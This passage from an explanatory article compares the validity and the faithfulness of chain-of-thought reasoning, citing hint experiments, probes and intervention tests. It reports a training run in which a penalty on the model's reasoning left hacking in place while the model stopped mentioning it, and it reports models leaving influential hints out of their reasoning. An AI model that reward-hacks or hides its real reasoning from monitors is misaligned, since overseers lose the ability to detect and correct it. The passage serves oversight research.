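The total reward also differs from a score based only on the final answer. If each step's reward measures its validity, a faulty step lowers the total even when the final answer is right. An answer-only score would give that solution full marks, and the theorem doesn't imply that a learner can recover the missing information about the faulty step. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that answer-only rewards reinforce solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

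Jia and colleagues also prove that when a learner can continue a solution from any point and check the answer, the change in the chance of success at each step can serve as an optimal process reward. This change is called the advantage. Like Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the chance of success, the advantage need not penalise an invalid step that leaves that chance unchanged.

### Training on what the model writes

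A step score that isn't used in training can reveal changes in a model's reasoning. Once the score becomes part of the reward, it can rise because the reasoning has improved or because the model has learned to write steps that the verifier scores highly. To tell which, researchers need a measurement that played no part in training, such as Arunkumar and colleagues' exact measure or Ye and colleagues' audit by Claude.

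Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

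Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's written reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for such terms would have wrongly thought that the model was improving.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it openly discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty would have changed what the model wrote much more than it reduced the hacking.

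In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the decline, although the comparison covers only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

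## Whether valid steps show how the model reached its answer

The Gemini 4 Argon run showed that training can change what a model writes more than what it does, but the two can also differ without such training. A valid chain of thought may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what led the model to its answer. Readers can judge validity from the argument alone, but not faithfulness, which also depends on the model that wrote it.

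Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set several conditions for faithfulness in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The answer must depend on the written reasoning and not on some other cause. The chain must include every important cause, though not every internal operation. They consider sound steps desirable but not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

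### A mismatch in each direction

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. On a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues did not grade the steps, but every step in such a chain could be valid even if the chain played no part in choosing the answer.

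*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case, in which an invalid chain changed the model's answer. In an algebra problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated 24% of 30% and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its chain to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The chain does not fully explain this answer, because 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, and nothing in the chain shows why the model chose 4.67% instead.

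### Hidden cues and damaged chains

In the best-known early test, researchers add a cue to the prompt and check whether it appears in the chain. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains contained detailed reasons for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

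Lanham and colleagues altered the chain instead of the prompt. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, whose chains averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, as in the television problem. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where they cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

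| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its chain most for algebra, where it did badly without one, and hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a chain can influence the answer without being good reasoning.

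On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after writing a chain than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without a chain.

Two further tests found no sign of hidden reasoning. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the chain's benefit did not come from extra computing time alone. Paraphrasing the chain barely affected accuracy, which suggests that its exact wording did not encode hidden information.

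These interventions can understate or overstate how much the model relied on a step. Barez and colleagues point out that models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so deleting a step may change nothing even if the model had used it. An edited chain may also be unlike anything the model would write, and the model's answer could change for that reason alone. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

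### The 2025 hint experiments and later measurements

Reasoning models write much longer chains, but these can still leave out what changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

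Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The low rates from 2025 therefore do not apply to reasoning models in general, but even the best model failed to acknowledge about one influential hint in ten.

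The rates also depend on the details of the test:

- **The hint.** Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% of "consistency" hints.
- **The text.** A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies, so someone who reads only the reply would miss most of them.
- **The judge.** In earlier work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

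A high rate is also limited evidence, because a chain can mention the hint and still misreport everything else.

Hint tests may be less useful for newer models because the hints seldom change their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. The paper quotes Anthropic, which acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness.

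Probes avoid this problem because they need no hint. Boppana and colleagues compared how well a probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations with how well another language model could predict it from the text so far. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe was much more accurate early in the chain. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. On GPQA, where questions need several steps of reasoning, the probe and the other model improved at nearly the same rate.

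Some MMLU chains also affected the answer. On a question about Python, the probe predicted an answer based on Python 2 until step 38, when the model wrote that Python 3 works differently. The probe's prediction then changed with the text. Reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about half as common per step in MMLU chains where the probe's confidence was high throughout, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty.

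An early, confident prediction does not prove that the rest of the chain was useless. The model may have been checking its answer, and might have changed it if it had found a problem.

### Why a step verifier cannot see the difference

A step verifier's verdict depends only on the problem and the chain of thought, not on the internal computation that produced the answer. If two different computations produce the same text for the same problem, they get the same verdict. A better verifier would make fewer mistakes about the steps, but it still could not tell the two computations apart.

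Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One of its internal features worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", while others did addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is valid (6 + 9 = 15, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, giving 95), so a step verifier would pass the explanation even though it leaves out the lookup, which shows up only in the activations.

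A verifier that checks for invalid or inconsistent steps can also catch some unfaithful chains. Suppose a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The written steps cannot have produced the answer, but the verifier detects the problem only because the steps are inconsistent. It would find no error if the written steps were valid but were not how the model reached its answer.

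Detecting the gap more generally requires changing the prompt, editing the chain or looking inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) looks inside the model, comparing the visible chain with how internal states change across layers and during the reasoning. Such methods need access to the model's weights, which many leading developers do not release. Barez and colleagues suggest training a text-only verifier on pairs of chains, one that the model used and one that it did not. The verifier might pick up differences in style, but it is unclear whether it would learn anything meaningful.

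### What a passing verdict licenses

If the verifier is right, a pass means that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who accepts the premises can rely on the conclusion. This holds whoever or whatever wrote the proof, even if it was found by luck, copied from a textbook or written after the answer was settled. Validity is therefore enough when checking a proof, and knowing how the model came up with it adds nothing.

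The same reasoning can apply outside mathematics. Barez and colleagues consider a medical model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis, but the explanation could hide a systematic error that would affect the next patient.

Valid steps are therefore not enough to predict how a model will answer other questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question in Multi-LogiEval because most of the answers are "yes", and adds a valid argument whenever one exists. For the problem about Olivia the photographer, it could write the correct two-step deduction, and a reader could safely conclude that she focused on rare wildlife. But a reader who assumed the model used this deduction to reach its answer would wrongly expect it to answer "no" to other questions when the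 logic requires it.

Mayne and colleagues found a real case in GPT-5.2's answers to a moral dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle is a coherent reason for the first choice, but it implies that the model would also continue in the second case.

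### The case for trusting explanations

Mayne and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations are useful for prediction. They asked 18 models for yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for explanations. Other models then predicted the answers to similar cases, with and without the explanation. The score is

normalised simulatability gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

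where A is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, for a gain of 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the results were similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them was wrong.

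Much of this gain may not come from models reporting their own computation. When the researchers instead used an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the other model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining gain is consistent across model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

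Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A written explanation has to leave things out, so a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of chains as unfaithful, but other tests classed many of these as faithful. For Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in up to 60% of the cases, so the chain had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

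They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a small Gemma model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 chains. This shows that the model could mention the hint, but not that any single chain was likely to, because a model could reach 90% over 16 attempts even if only about 13% of its chains mentioned the hint. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

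Another defence is that a model must use its chain when a problem is too hard to solve without one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that chains tend to be faithful in such cases, and the GPQA results fit this view. Validity and faithfulness may therefore occur together more often on hard problems. But step verifiers are also least accurate on hard problems, so a pass is weaker evidence that the steps are valid.

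### Measuring the two separately

Nwadike and colleagues recommend reporting validity and faithfulness separately. For validity, they propose the share of steps that pass a check, averaged over solutions, and the share of solutions in which every step passes. For faithfulness, they propose an intervention rate, which is how often changing a step that ought to matter affects the answer as expected.

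Suppose a model writes ten five-step solutions with one faulty step in total, so 98% of its steps are valid and 90% of its solutions are fully valid. If researchers change a key step in each solution and the answer changes as expected in only three, the intervention rate is 30%. The model's arguments would be mostly reliable but weak evidence of how it reaches its answers. Averaging the results into a single "reasoning score" would hide this difference.

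The intervention rate needs careful interpretation because a model that notices and corrects the altered step will keep its original answer. This lowers the rate, even though users would want the model to correct the error. Researchers also have to decide which steps should matter, and they cannot reliably tell from the text, because *ReasoningFlow* found that the causal links between steps do not match the written structure.
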